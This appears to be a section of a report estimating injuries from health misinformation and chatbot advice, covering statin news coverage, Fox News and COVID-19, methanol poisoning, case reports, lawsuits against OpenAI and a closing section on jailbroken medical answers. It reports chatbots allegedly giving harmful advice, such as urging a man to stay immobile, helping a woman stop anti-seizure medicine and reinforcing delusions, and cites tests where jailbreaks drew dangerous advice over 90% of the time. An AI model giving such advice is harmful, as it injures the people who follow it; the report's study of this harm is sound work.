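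Two checks support a link with the coverage. Prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which people also take for life to prevent damage, did not change. The effect also did not appear when Matthews and colleagues reran the analysis as if the coverage had happened a year earlier. However, something else that affected only statins could still have caused the effect.

Matthews and colleagues estimate that 218,971 extra people across the UK stopped taking a statin. To estimate the resulting harm, they assumed that each person had a 20% risk of a cardiovascular event over ten years and that statins would have cut that risk by 19%. They also allowed for people who would have stopped or died anyway. If two-thirds of those who stopped soon restarted, as an earlier study suggested, they estimate 2,173 extra events over ten years. If nobody restarted, they estimate 6,372. The Australian method would have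 given between 5,500 and 10,400 events in only five years. Estimates based on the same number of people stopping can therefore differ almost fivefold.

A French projection is based on much less evidence. *Evaluation of the impact of the recent controversy over statins in France* (2013) reports that 24.3% of 37 patients without cardiovascular disease and 8.6% of 105 patients with it, or about nine people in each group, told their cardiologists that they intended to stop taking statins. The study projected 4,992 major cardiovascular events nationwide from these 18 patients' intentions.

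### Heart attacks in Denmark

In *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015) used Denmark's national registers of prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths to count heart attacks among 674,900 people aged 40 or over who started a statin between 1995 and 2010. About 14% of them did not collect a second prescription within six months.

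Nielsen read 1,931 news stories about statins and graded 110 as negative, 731 as positive and the rest as neutral. The registers don't record what anyone read, so the researchers scored each patient's exposure by adding up the negative stories published in the six months after the patient's first prescription. They weighted each story by the size of its audience and left out local outlets from other regions. A one-unit increase in the score, roughly one story reaching the whole country, was associated with 9% higher odds of stopping statins early. A similar amount of positive coverage was associated with 8% lower odds.

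The researchers then matched people who had stopped early with similar people who had continued. After ten years, 9.9% of those who had stopped had suffered a heart attack, compared with 8.0% of those who had continued. Combining the two results, Nielsen and Nordestgaard calculate that negative news raised the risk of a heart attack by 2% by leading people to stop early.

That 2% looks too high. A 9% rise in the odds of stopping increases the share of people who stop from about 14% to about 15%, which is roughly 11 more people in every 1,000. If stopping adds 1.9 percentage points to each person's risk, those 11 people would have 0.2 extra heart attacks over ten years. About 80 of the 1,000 would have a heart attack anyway, so the increase is about a quarter of 1%. The published method multiplies the logarithms of the two ratios, which in effect treats a 9% rise in the odds as if nine more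 people in every 100 had stopped.

Even the smaller figure is right only if the news caused people to stop and stopping caused the heart attacks. Statisticians writing for the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that explains research to journalists, point out that people who started a statin on the same date have almost the same exposure score. Anything else that changed over the years could look like an effect of the news, and the study's simple adjustment for time may not correct for this. They add that positive stories far outnumbered negative ones, so the coverage as a whole may have kept people on statins.

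Negative statin stories were also associated with 15% higher odds of stopping blood-pressure drugs. The stories may have put people off medicines in general, or the score may have reflected an unrelated trend. Jerry Avorn, a Harvard doctor whom Seaman (2015) interviewed for *Negative news about statins tied to people quitting the pills*, raised this objection. He also pointed out that people who don't take their medicines as prescribed are more likely to smoke and to avoid exercise, which would give them more heart attacks even if statins did nothing.

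*Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* shows how misleading it can be to compare people who stop statins with people who continue. It followed people aged 70 or over with several chronic illnesses for a year. Of those who stopped statins, 27% died or had a cardiovascular event, compared with 18% of those who continued. But almost all of the difference came from deaths unrelated to the heart or circulation, which statins would have done little to prevent. Some of these patients had probably stopped because they were already seriously ill.

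Trials leave little doubt that statins prevent heart attacks, so some people who stopped taking them because of the news probably had a heart attack as a result, though the number is much less certain.

| | Australia | UK | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers counted | Statins dispensed | Prescriptions not renewed | Prescriptions not renewed, heart attacks and deaths |
| How they got from stopping to injury | Trial results | Trial results | Comparison of people who stopped and people who continued |
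| How they judged exposure | Date of broadcast | Dates of heavy coverage | Date, region and size of audience |
| Biggest doubt about the injuries | How long people stayed off statins | How many restarted | Whether people who stop are less healthy in other ways |

### Two Fox News programmes

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, ran back to back on Fox News. They had similar politics and viewers, but covered the new coronavirus differently. Tucker Carlson warned from early February that it could be very serious. Sean Hannity largely ignored it until the end of that month, then compared it with flu and car accidents. By mid-March both were treating it as an emergency.

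*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to estimate the effect on COVID-19 cases and deaths. The paper defines misinformation as statements that turned out to be false, whether or not they were reasonable at the time. Many experts also played down the threat in February.

They first surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over. Compared with other Fox viewers, *Hannity* viewers said they had begun taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often and keeping their distance, four or five days later, and Carlson's viewers three or four days earlier. The programmes may have influenced them, or cautious people may have preferred Carlson.

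To separate these explanations, Bursztyn and colleagues used an instrumental variable, meaning something that can affect people's health only by changing which programme they see. For each area, they multiplied the share of televisions switched on when *Hannity* began by the popularity of Fox News. They left *Hannity*'s viewers out of the first number and both programmes out of the second, so that neither reflected a local taste for one host over the other.

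An invented example with four towns shows the logic. Fox News is popular in two of them, and hardly anyone watches it in the other two. Within each pair, people in one town turn on the television at eight, when Carlson is on, and people in the other turn it on at nine, when Hannity is on.

| | Cases in the eight o'clock town | Cases in the nine o'clock town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News is popular | 100 | 140 | 40 |
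| Fox News is unpopular | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Hannity can't explain the difference of 10 cases in places where hardly anyone watches Fox, so it must come from something else about places where people watch television late, such as more evenings out. Subtracting those 10 cases from the difference of 40 leaves 30 that the programmes could explain.

The method assumes that Hannity's programme is the only reason late viewing would matter more where Fox is popular. If going out in the evening were especially risky in conservative areas, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to Hannity. Bursztyn and colleagues can't rule this out completely, but they found that their instrument was unrelated to many other local characteristics. They got similar results using the time of sunset, which also affects when people watch television. The timing fits too, since the gap in cases opened after the programmes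 diverged and began to shrink after they converged.

Areas where viewing leaned towards *Hannity* over Carlson's show by one standard deviation more had about 34% more cases on 14 March and 24% more deaths on 28 March. These are percentages of small numbers, since the whole country had recorded only about 3,800 deaths by late March. Carlson's early warnings were also unusual, so part of the difference may be lives that he saved.

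*The effect of Fox News on health behavior during COVID-19* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2023) provides some support using a different method. Cable companies give Fox News different channel numbers in different places, more or less at random, and these numbers affect how many people watch. Where more people watched Fox, they kept less distance from others and bought fewer masks and cleaning products, but the study did not measure illness.

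### How contagion enlarges the effect

*Hannity* had about 4.2 million viewers a day, a little over 1% of Americans. A programme with that audience could hardly have changed deaths from heart disease by a quarter, but it could have a larger effect on COVID-19 deaths because the disease is contagious. Suppose that each infected person infects an average of 2.5 others in one area and 2.6 in another, where a few people are slower to take precautions. This 4% difference compounds each time the virus is passed on. After seven rounds of infection, which might take five weeks, the second area has 32% more new cases.

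Bursztyn and colleagues put the delays from their survey into a more detailed epidemic model and found effects about as large as their earlier estimates. Many of the extra people infected had probably never watched the programme. An unsafe chatbot answer about an infectious disease can likewise harm people other than the user, for example by telling someone with measles to go to work. An unsafe answer about chest pain mainly endangers the person who asked.

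### Methanol poisoning in Iran

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, an industrial alcohol that can cause blindness, brain damage and death. News reports blamed a false belief that drinking alcohol protected people from the virus, but the evidence that this belief caused most of the deaths is weak.

*Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) gives two official counts for 23 February to 2 May 2020. The health ministry recorded 5,876 hospital admissions and 534 deaths in hospital. The Legal Medicine Organization, which certifies unnatural deaths, recorded 800 deaths. Its count includes people who died outside hospital and cases that doctors had missed, so it is probably closer to the true number of deaths.

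The two counts imply that 9% to 14% of the people poisoned died. The 14% is misleading because it is all deaths, including those outside hospital, divided by hospital admissions alone. Neither figure includes people who recovered at home.

Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues could not tell how many people had drunk methanol as a remedy. Two years later, several of the same researchers were able to answer that question for some of the patients. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* (Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) covered 795 adults treated at 13 hospitals, 84 of whom died.

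| Reason for drinking | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 653 | 82.1% |
| To prevent or cure COVID-19 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Accident | 28 | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 89 | 11.2% |

If these shares apply to the 800 deaths, about 25 of the dead had been trying to protect or cure themselves. Adding everyone whose reason was unknown raises the number to about 115. Both figures are rough, because the hospitals were in only 11 of Iran's 31 provinces and patients may not have accurately reported why they drank. Alcohol is illegal in Iran, so some may have preferred to give a medical reason. Others may have drunk both for pleasure and in the hope that it would help.

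The false cure could also have killed people who never believed it. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* describes how fear of the virus caused a shortage of disinfectants, which raised demand for ethanol, the alcohol in drinks and hand sanitiser. Some sellers then disguised methanol as ethanol. Sound advice to disinfect hands added to the demand, and rumours about drinking alcohol would have done so too. *Electrocardiographic findings of methanol toxicity*, a study of patients in Iran, attributes methanol poisoning to both the false beliefs and the ban on alcohol, which leaves people dependent on homemade drink.

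Iran also had outbreaks of methanol poisoning before the pandemic. One in 2018 put 768 people in hospital and killed 96. The 2020 outbreak was almost eight times as large, so something about the pandemic made it much worse. The false cure may have caused between about 25 deaths, if it killed only people who believed it, and about 700, if it caused the entire increase over the 2018 outbreak. The lower end has better support, because the false cure was not the only reason more people were drinking contaminated alcohol.

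### Cancer patients who refuse standard treatment

Cancer registries provide evidence on the injury rate among people who choose alternative medicine, but not on whether misleading information led them to choose it.

In the best-known study, by Johnson and colleagues (2018), women with breast cancer who used only alternative medicine died at nearly six times the rate of women who had standard treatment, according to the summary in *From standard therapy refusal to rare metastases*. The finding rests on few patients. *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research covering 2004 to 2013 included only 123 breast cancer patients who used such treatments.

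Ayoade and colleagues examined the records of 2.16 million American women diagnosed between 2011 and 2021.

| Treatment | Women | Alive after five years | Death rate relative to standard treatment, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 2,106,665 | 85.4% | 1 |
| Standard and alternative | 568 | 81.2% | 1.45 |
| Alternative only | 273 | 60.1% | 3.67 |
| None | 49,713 | 47.8% | 3.53 |

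Before any adjustment, about 25 more women in every 100 died within five years among those who used only alternative medicine than among those who had standard treatment. The women who used only alternative medicine were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so their general health doesn't explain the difference. But more of them had advanced cancer at diagnosis. Ayoade and colleagues adjusted for cancer stage, but it was missing from about a third of these women's records.

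After adjustment, women who used only alternative medicine died at about the same rate as those who had no treatment. The main danger therefore seems to be going without effective treatment, with the remedies themselves adding little. A chatbot's answer could cause the same kind of harm by leaving out a treatment the person needs. Women who combined alternative medicine with standard treatment also skipped some standard care. Among those with the earliest stage of cancer, 35% had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of women who had only standard treatment.

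### How dangerous the action is

These studies give very different injury rates for people who act on misleading information or make the kind of choice it encourages.

| Action | Injury among people who take it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a statin, UK model | 1% to 3% have an extra cardiovascular event | 10 years |
| Stopping a statin, Australian model | 2.5% to 5% have an extra cardiovascular event | 5 years |
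| Using only alternative medicine for breast cancer | About 25% more die, before adjustment | 5 years |
| Drinking methanol and reaching hospital | 11% die, and about 22% of survivors have lasting damage | Days |

The methanol figures leave out people who drank it but never needed a hospital, so the injury rate among everyone who drank it is lower. The statin figures are averages across people with very different risks. *Statin Discontinuation and Cardiovascular Events Among Older People in Denmark* found that stopping raised the risk by a similar proportion whether or not people already had cardiovascular disease. But those who had it started at higher risk, so stopping led to more extra events among them.

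Stopping statins may do some people no harm. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* describes a small randomized trial in patients expected to live for less than a year. Those who stopped their statins had a better quality of life and no significant increase in deaths. None of the three projections of cardiovascular events accounts for benefits like this, or for relief from side effects.

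### What made the information injurious

A small risk to many people can cause more injuries than a large risk to a few. In the British model, at least 2,173 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event because they stopped taking a statin, although at least 97% of those who stopped were not harmed in this way. Using only alternative medicine for breast cancer is far more dangerous, but Ayoade and colleagues found 273 women who did so in 11 years of records. At 25 extra deaths per 100 women, that is about 70 deaths.

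The effects probably depended on trust in the source as well as reach, since people ignore most of what they see. *Catalyst* was a science programme on a national broadcaster, and Hannity's audience had chosen to watch a host they presumably trusted. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that about 24% of viewers who would otherwise have changed their behaviour by 1 March delayed doing so because they watched Hannity rather than Carlson. That is far more than the effect of a single false vaccine post. No study here tested the same message from different sources, so the role of trust is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

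The actions were also easy. Someone can stop taking a statin by not going to the pharmacy, and put off precautions by carrying on as usual. Stopping a statin doesn't feel dangerous either, because the patient notices no difference at first and any heart attack may be years away. People seem harder to dissuade from treatment soon after a medical emergency. Matthews and colleagues found no fall in the share of patients who started a statin after a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. Patients who had taken statins for more than a year were more likely to stop after the coverage than those who had started recently.

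By these measures, chatbot answers are most likely to cause widespread harm when they sound plausible, concern common conditions, and tell people to wait or to stop taking a medicine. Symptomate's users were most willing to accept that kind of advice. Instructions to take something poisonous would injure a larger share of the people who followed them, but probably far fewer people would follow them.

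The harm also depends on how much time people have to change their minds. Half of the *Catalyst* viewers who stopped their medicine had restarted by the time of the survey, and Matthews and colleagues' lower estimate assumes that two-thirds of British patients restarted within a year. People who drink methanol have much less time. None of the Iranian patients who died had reached hospital within six hours of drinking it, and half had taken at least a day.

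## What injuries from online and AI health advice have been recorded?

The statin and Fox News studies inferred injuries from statistics about large populations and did not identify individual people hurt by bad information. Another approach is to look for those people in medical journals, lawsuits, hospital notes and databases of AI failures. These records suggest that chatbots have contributed to some serious injuries and deaths, but they contain few cases, and nobody knows what share of all injuries they include.

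### The early internet

In the early years of the web, medical journals published many warnings that patients would hurt themselves by following bad advice online. Crocco, Villasis-Keever and Jadad (2002), in *Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information*, searched five research databases for reports of such harm. They found 1,512 abstracts, read 186 papers in full, and identified three that described a case of harm. One described two people whose poor searches had caused them emotional harm. Another described a cancer patient who had liver and kidney failure after finding misinformation about a medicine, and the third described dogs that had been poisoned.

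Crocco and colleagues gave three possible explanations for finding so little harm. Online health information might rarely hurt anyone, people might not report the harm, or the published literature might be biased. They could not tell from their review which of these applied.

A later survey suggests that under-reporting was a large part of the reason so few cases had been recorded. *The internet's downsides* (Fox, 2012) reports that the Pew Research Center found in 2010 that 3% of American adults had been harmed by following medical advice or information from the internet, or knew someone who had. One per cent described the harm as minor, 1% as moderate and 1% as serious, while 30% reported that such information had helped.

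Three per cent of American adults was about 7 million people, but far fewer had been harmed, because several people could answer yes about the same injury. If each adult would hear about an injury to any of 20 friends and relatives, each injured person could account for 21 yes answers, and the total would be about 330,000 injured people over all the years that Americans had been online. Some respondents probably also misunderstood the question. If 1 in 100 answered yes for that reason, they would make up a third of the 3%. But even if only 30,000 people had been injured, medical journals had described almost none of them.

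### A case of bromide poisoning

The most widely retold injury involving a chatbot comes from a case report of a single patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and at first told the doctors he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

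His blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, which is part of table salt. The doctors suspected a false reading and, after consulting poison specialists, concluded that the cause was bromide, a chemically similar substance that can register as chloride on the test. His bromide level was more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common sedative, and doctors think it contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The man recovered over three weeks in hospital.

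Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the dangers of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The doctors never saw that conversation and knew only that the man had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but his conversation may have been quite different.

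Later versions of the story leave out this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports as fact that ChatGPT suggested he swap one salt for the other. UVA Health's *Instead of AI Try Poison Control*, from a Virginia hospital system, goes further, saying he was told the swap "was a good choice". If ChatGPT only listed bromide as a chemical substitute, its answer was incomplete, and the idea of eating it was the man's own.

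It is also unclear what he would have done without ChatGPT. He already distilled his own water and wanted to cut out chloride, so he might have found bromide through a web search. But he might equally have found no substitute and given up. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

Unusual injuries like this one are more likely to appear in case reports. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to be worth publishing, and the blood test gave the doctors a reason to ask what the man had been eating. The man with chest pain in the opening example would look like any other patient who came to hospital late with a heart attack. Unless he mentioned the chatbot, nobody would connect it with his injury, and even if he did, few journals would publish the case. Injuries from ordinary delays are therefore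 probably much more common, relative to rare poisonings, than case reports suggest.

Psychiatric case reports raise another difficulty, because the patient's illness may have several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors in the patient's deterioration but not the main one. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it caused or worsened one.

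### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can provide the text of the conversation, which the doctors in the bromide case lacked. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His lawyers set out his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt doctors dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. When he asked in October why his thigh kept going numb, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such advice became rarer as his questions became more personal. He uploaded X-rays and lab results, and ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It also wrote him a recovery plan.

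By the summer of 2025, Winters was having dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner, move as little as possible, and treat his condition as serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes. He followed this advice. On 13 July, a couple of weeks later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

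This is medically plausible, since sitting still for long periods raises the risk of clots, and groin pain can be a sign of one. If the quotations are accurate and complete, ChatGPT made an error of commission (telling him to stay in the recliner) and an error of omission (not sending him to a doctor). But the complaint is one side's account, and it quotes only some of several hundred messages. The two sides could also dispute what Winters would have done without ChatGPT. He alleges that relatives urged him to get medical care and that ChatGPT persuaded him not to. OpenAI could answer that he had lost confidence in doctors before he used ChatGPT.

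OpenAI made a more general argument in reply to a similar suit over the fatal overdose of a young man named Sam Nelson. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". The change of version matters for predicting future harm, because newer models may not make the same mistakes, but it doesn't affect whether the old version caused an injury. The statement about medical care describes how people should use ChatGPT, and Winters did not use it that way.

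The suit also asks the court to order better safeguards. OpenAI still expanded its health service, according to the title of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California has combined multiple suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco. Winters's suit concerns the same model and began in the same court, so it may join them.

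A second suit concerns the death of Bowen Wan, a woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy who had lost her job and was lonely. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, from 400 mg towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors called this unsafe. She died in 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a poorly understood event that often follows a seizure. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents accuse ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence by designing the schedule for reducing the drug.

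People with epilepsy sometimes die this way even while taking their medicine, but uncontrolled seizures make such a death more likely, so the alleged link is credible. Wan also used ChatGPT far more than most people. She sent roughly 80,000 messages in 2025, an average of more than 1,500 a week. Many were not about medicine, but an estimate based on the average user would not account for someone like her.

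Winters says ChatGPT told him to wait, and Wan's parents say it helped her stop a medicine. The statin studies suggested that both kinds of advice could cause widespread harm because they are easy to follow. Two lawsuits can't show whether such harm is widespread, because lawyers choose cases with severe injuries and a clear story.

The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of injuries for the same reason. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another suit. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's family, so the total depends partly on how many clients a few lawyers accept. A suit also requires an injury serious enough to justify the cost, a saved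 conversation, and somebody willing to sue. People who lose a week's work after following bad advice will rarely go to court, and if someone who lives alone dies, there may be nobody to read their messages.

### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Hospital notes avoid some of this selection because staff write them about every patient. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard examined the records of all 53,974 people who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of those words.

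The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read each note for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms. They agreed that there were such signs for 38 patients.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety and other problems | 16, with fewer than 5 in each category |

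The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

Reiter correctly points out that the 38 cases are less than 0.1% of the 53,974 patients, but this percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot. The patients include people who never used one, people whose only contact with the service was before ChatGPT existed, and people who used one but never mentioned it, since staff did not routinely ask. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30%, but that doesn't measure the risk either. Staff had more reason to write about a chatbot that featured in a patient's delusions than one used for everyday tasks.

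Invented numbers show how wide the range is. If half of the patients used chatbots and the notes recorded half of the harmful cases, there were 76 cases among about 27,000 users, or 0.3%. If a fifth used them and the notes recorded a tenth of the cases, there were 380 among about 10,800 users, or 3.5%. The search also missed cases because it did not include the names of other chatbots.

The notes don't prove that chatbots caused any of the harm either. Olsen and colleagues stress that nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. Their definition of potential harm included delusions about a chatbot, and people with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before AI. It also included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not the chatbot answered. For some patients, asking may have been a sign of their illness rather than something that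 made it worse.

Unlike a television, a chatbot can agree with a delusion and elaborate on it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, who led the study, says he believes there are many more cases than the 38 recorded, and argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. He also thinks staff awareness explains part of the rise in recorded cases over time. A doctor who has read about chatbots and delusions is more likely to ask about them, so recorded cases could rise even if injuries did not.

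Some clinicians have published counts of their own patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt University saw seven patients in a year whose delusions worsened after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated who were facing violent felony charges. Only the second count includes the total number of people seen, but two out of 30 could reflect a true rate from about 1% to 22%, and few chatbot users resemble people charged with violent crimes.

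### What incident databases count

Several websites collect reports of harm from AI, and Reiter lists two that cover health. The Human Line Project publishes stories that people submit or that have appeared in the media. The AI Incident Database is larger but less carefully edited. Neither can show how often such harm occurs, because most people have never heard of these sites and would not think to report an injury to them.

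The AI Incident Database distinguishes an incident from the reports about it, which helps prevent well-known cases from being counted more than once. It files the bromide case report, along with other accounts of the same event, under an incident whose title begins "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide". The case appears in a medical journal, the database, Live Science and UVA Health's advice to patients, so adding up mentions across those sources would count one man four times.

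Other entries involve no identifiable injury. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to classify them. An "incident" is supposed to involve actual harm, and a "hazard" only potential harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* covers studies in which researchers put health questions to chatbots and judged about half of the answers problematic. The studies involved no patients, but the monitor labelled them an incident. Its automatically generated explanation was that many people use chatbots for health questions, so the harm must be "realized or ongoing".

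That reasoning leaves out how often people follow the advice and how often following it injures them. With so many users, an answer like those in the studies has probably injured someone, but the entry doesn't identify anyone.

The monitor also overstated the Danish findings. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) says chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and suicides, although Olsen and colleagues warned that their notes were not evidence of causation. The OECD states that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views. The entries are useful for finding news stories, but their number could rise just because journalists are writing more about AI.

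### Poison centres

Poison centres seem a more promising source, because they already collect details about what people swallowed and why. America's Poison Centers (2026) reports that the 53 American centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024. If 1 in 10,000 of those cases involved AI advice, there would be about 240 a year, and they could easily go unnoticed unless staff asked each caller about AI and recorded the answers consistently.

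Warnings from individual poison centres rely on examples. UVA Health, whose hospital runs a poison centre, describes several people who followed AI advice, including the man with bromide poisoning. In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, the emergency doctor Craig Smollin explains that such advice can go wrong because the danger depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. These are good reasons to call a poison centre, but they don't show how many people have been hurt by asking a chatbot instead.

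### From recorded cases to an estimate

Using recorded cases to estimate harm requires knowing what share of injuries are recorded and how many medical answers chatbots give, and nobody has measured either well.

Suppose researchers search every source, remove duplicates, and find 50 people injured by AI health advice in a year. The true number is 500 if 10% of injuries are recorded, or 5,000 if only 1% are. The risk per answer depends on how many answers people received. Judging by KFF's figures, regular users ask roughly nine health questions a month, so 100 million of them would receive about 11 billion answers a year. The table uses totals of 1 billion and 10 billion answers.

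| Share of injuries recorded | Actual injuries | Risk per answer, 1 billion answers | Risk per answer, 10 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The same 50 cases are compatible with risks that differ by a factor of 100. Even the highest of these risks is well below the 1 in 20,000 used in the report's first worked example. At 10 billion answers a year, a risk of 1 in 20,000 would mean 500,000 injuries, of which only 1 in 10,000 would have been recorded.

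A low recording rate is plausible because several things have to happen before an injury becomes public. Suppose the patient or a relative connects the injury with the AI answer in 30% of cases and tells a doctor or lawyer in 40% of those. If the doctor or lawyer writes it down half the time, and one in ten of those accounts is published, then 0.6% of injuries are recorded (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1). Many countries have had reporting schemes for medicines for decades, yet doctors and patients report only a small minority of side effects. Chatbots have no equivalent scheme, and an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of the harm they cause.

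The share of injuries recorded also varies with severity. For example, a death is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a rash is. The next table divides the 50 invented cases by severity and gives each group a separate recording rate.

| Injury | Recorded cases | Share recorded | Actual injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Severe | 30 | 3% | 1,000 |
| Mild or moderate | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

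Severe or fatal injuries make up 80% of the recorded cases but only about 10% of all injuries. Applying a single reporting rate of 1% to all 50 cases would give estimates of 1,000 deaths and 1,000 mild or moderate injuries, overestimating deaths by a factor of ten and underestimating mild or moderate injuries by the same factor.

Correcting for under-reporting can also multiply mistakes in the count. If half of the 50 people would have been injured even without AI, every estimate above is twice as high as it should be. Finding out what the advice changed requires examining cases such as Winters's one by one, and the answer will often remain uncertain.

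Following a known group of users avoids the problem of missing records. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients talked to a Google chatbot before a medical appointment while doctors watched. The doctors could stop a conversation if they feared harm. They never did, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. An event that occurs in none of 100 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without an injury, and the researchers would have to follow up with every patient.

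National statistics can rule out only very large effects. About 3 million Americans die each year, so an extra 1,000 deaths from AI advice would raise the total by 0.03%, far less than the difference between a mild and a severe flu season. Rare injuries are easier to spot than common ones. If chatbots had led even a few hundred people to eat sodium bromide, hospitals would probably have noticed the return of bromism, a disease most doctors have never seen, whereas a few hundred extra heart attacks among people who waited too long to seek care would go unnoticed.

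## What harm do jailbroken answers add to what would happen anyway?

As far as the published accounts show, Scott Winters, Bowen Wan and the man with bromide poisoning all asked ChatGPT ordinary questions without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks look alarming mainly because they work so well in tests. Milton reports in *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* that South Korean researchers got dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in more than 90% of simulated cases.

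The harm from jailbreaks depends partly on how many people try them outside a laboratory, whether they act on the answers, and what they would have done after a refusal. The success rate measures none of these, so a high rate doesn't show that jailbreaks injure many people. In the harm formula, it replaces only the unsafe share, and only for conversations that someone attacks.

Shocking advice can be less likely to injure someone than advice that sounds milder. In the South Korean tests, the chatbots recommended thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women. A real patient in the US or Europe would still need a prescription, and strict rules there are meant to keep the drug away from anyone who is pregnant. Advice to take too much of a painkiller that the patient already has at home sounds less shocking but is easier to follow.

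A low success rate would not be very reassuring either, because a user can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

The harm also depends on who receives the answer. This may be the user who asked for it, a patient whose advice an attacker has tampered with, or readers of false health material that someone publishes.

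### Users who want the answer for themselves

About a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 200 million people, ask it about health each week, according to OpenAI data cited in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. If 1 in 10,000 of them used a jailbreak to get a dangerous answer, that would be 20,000 people a week, but the real share is unknown.

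People who get jailbroken answers must vary enormously in how likely they are to act on them. A novelist checking a plot or a student testing what the chatbot will say will not act on the answer. Someone who already has the pills and wants to know how many to take may well act on it within the hour. The injury rate among those who act can also be very high, since the requests that safeguards block include questions about overdoses and poisons.

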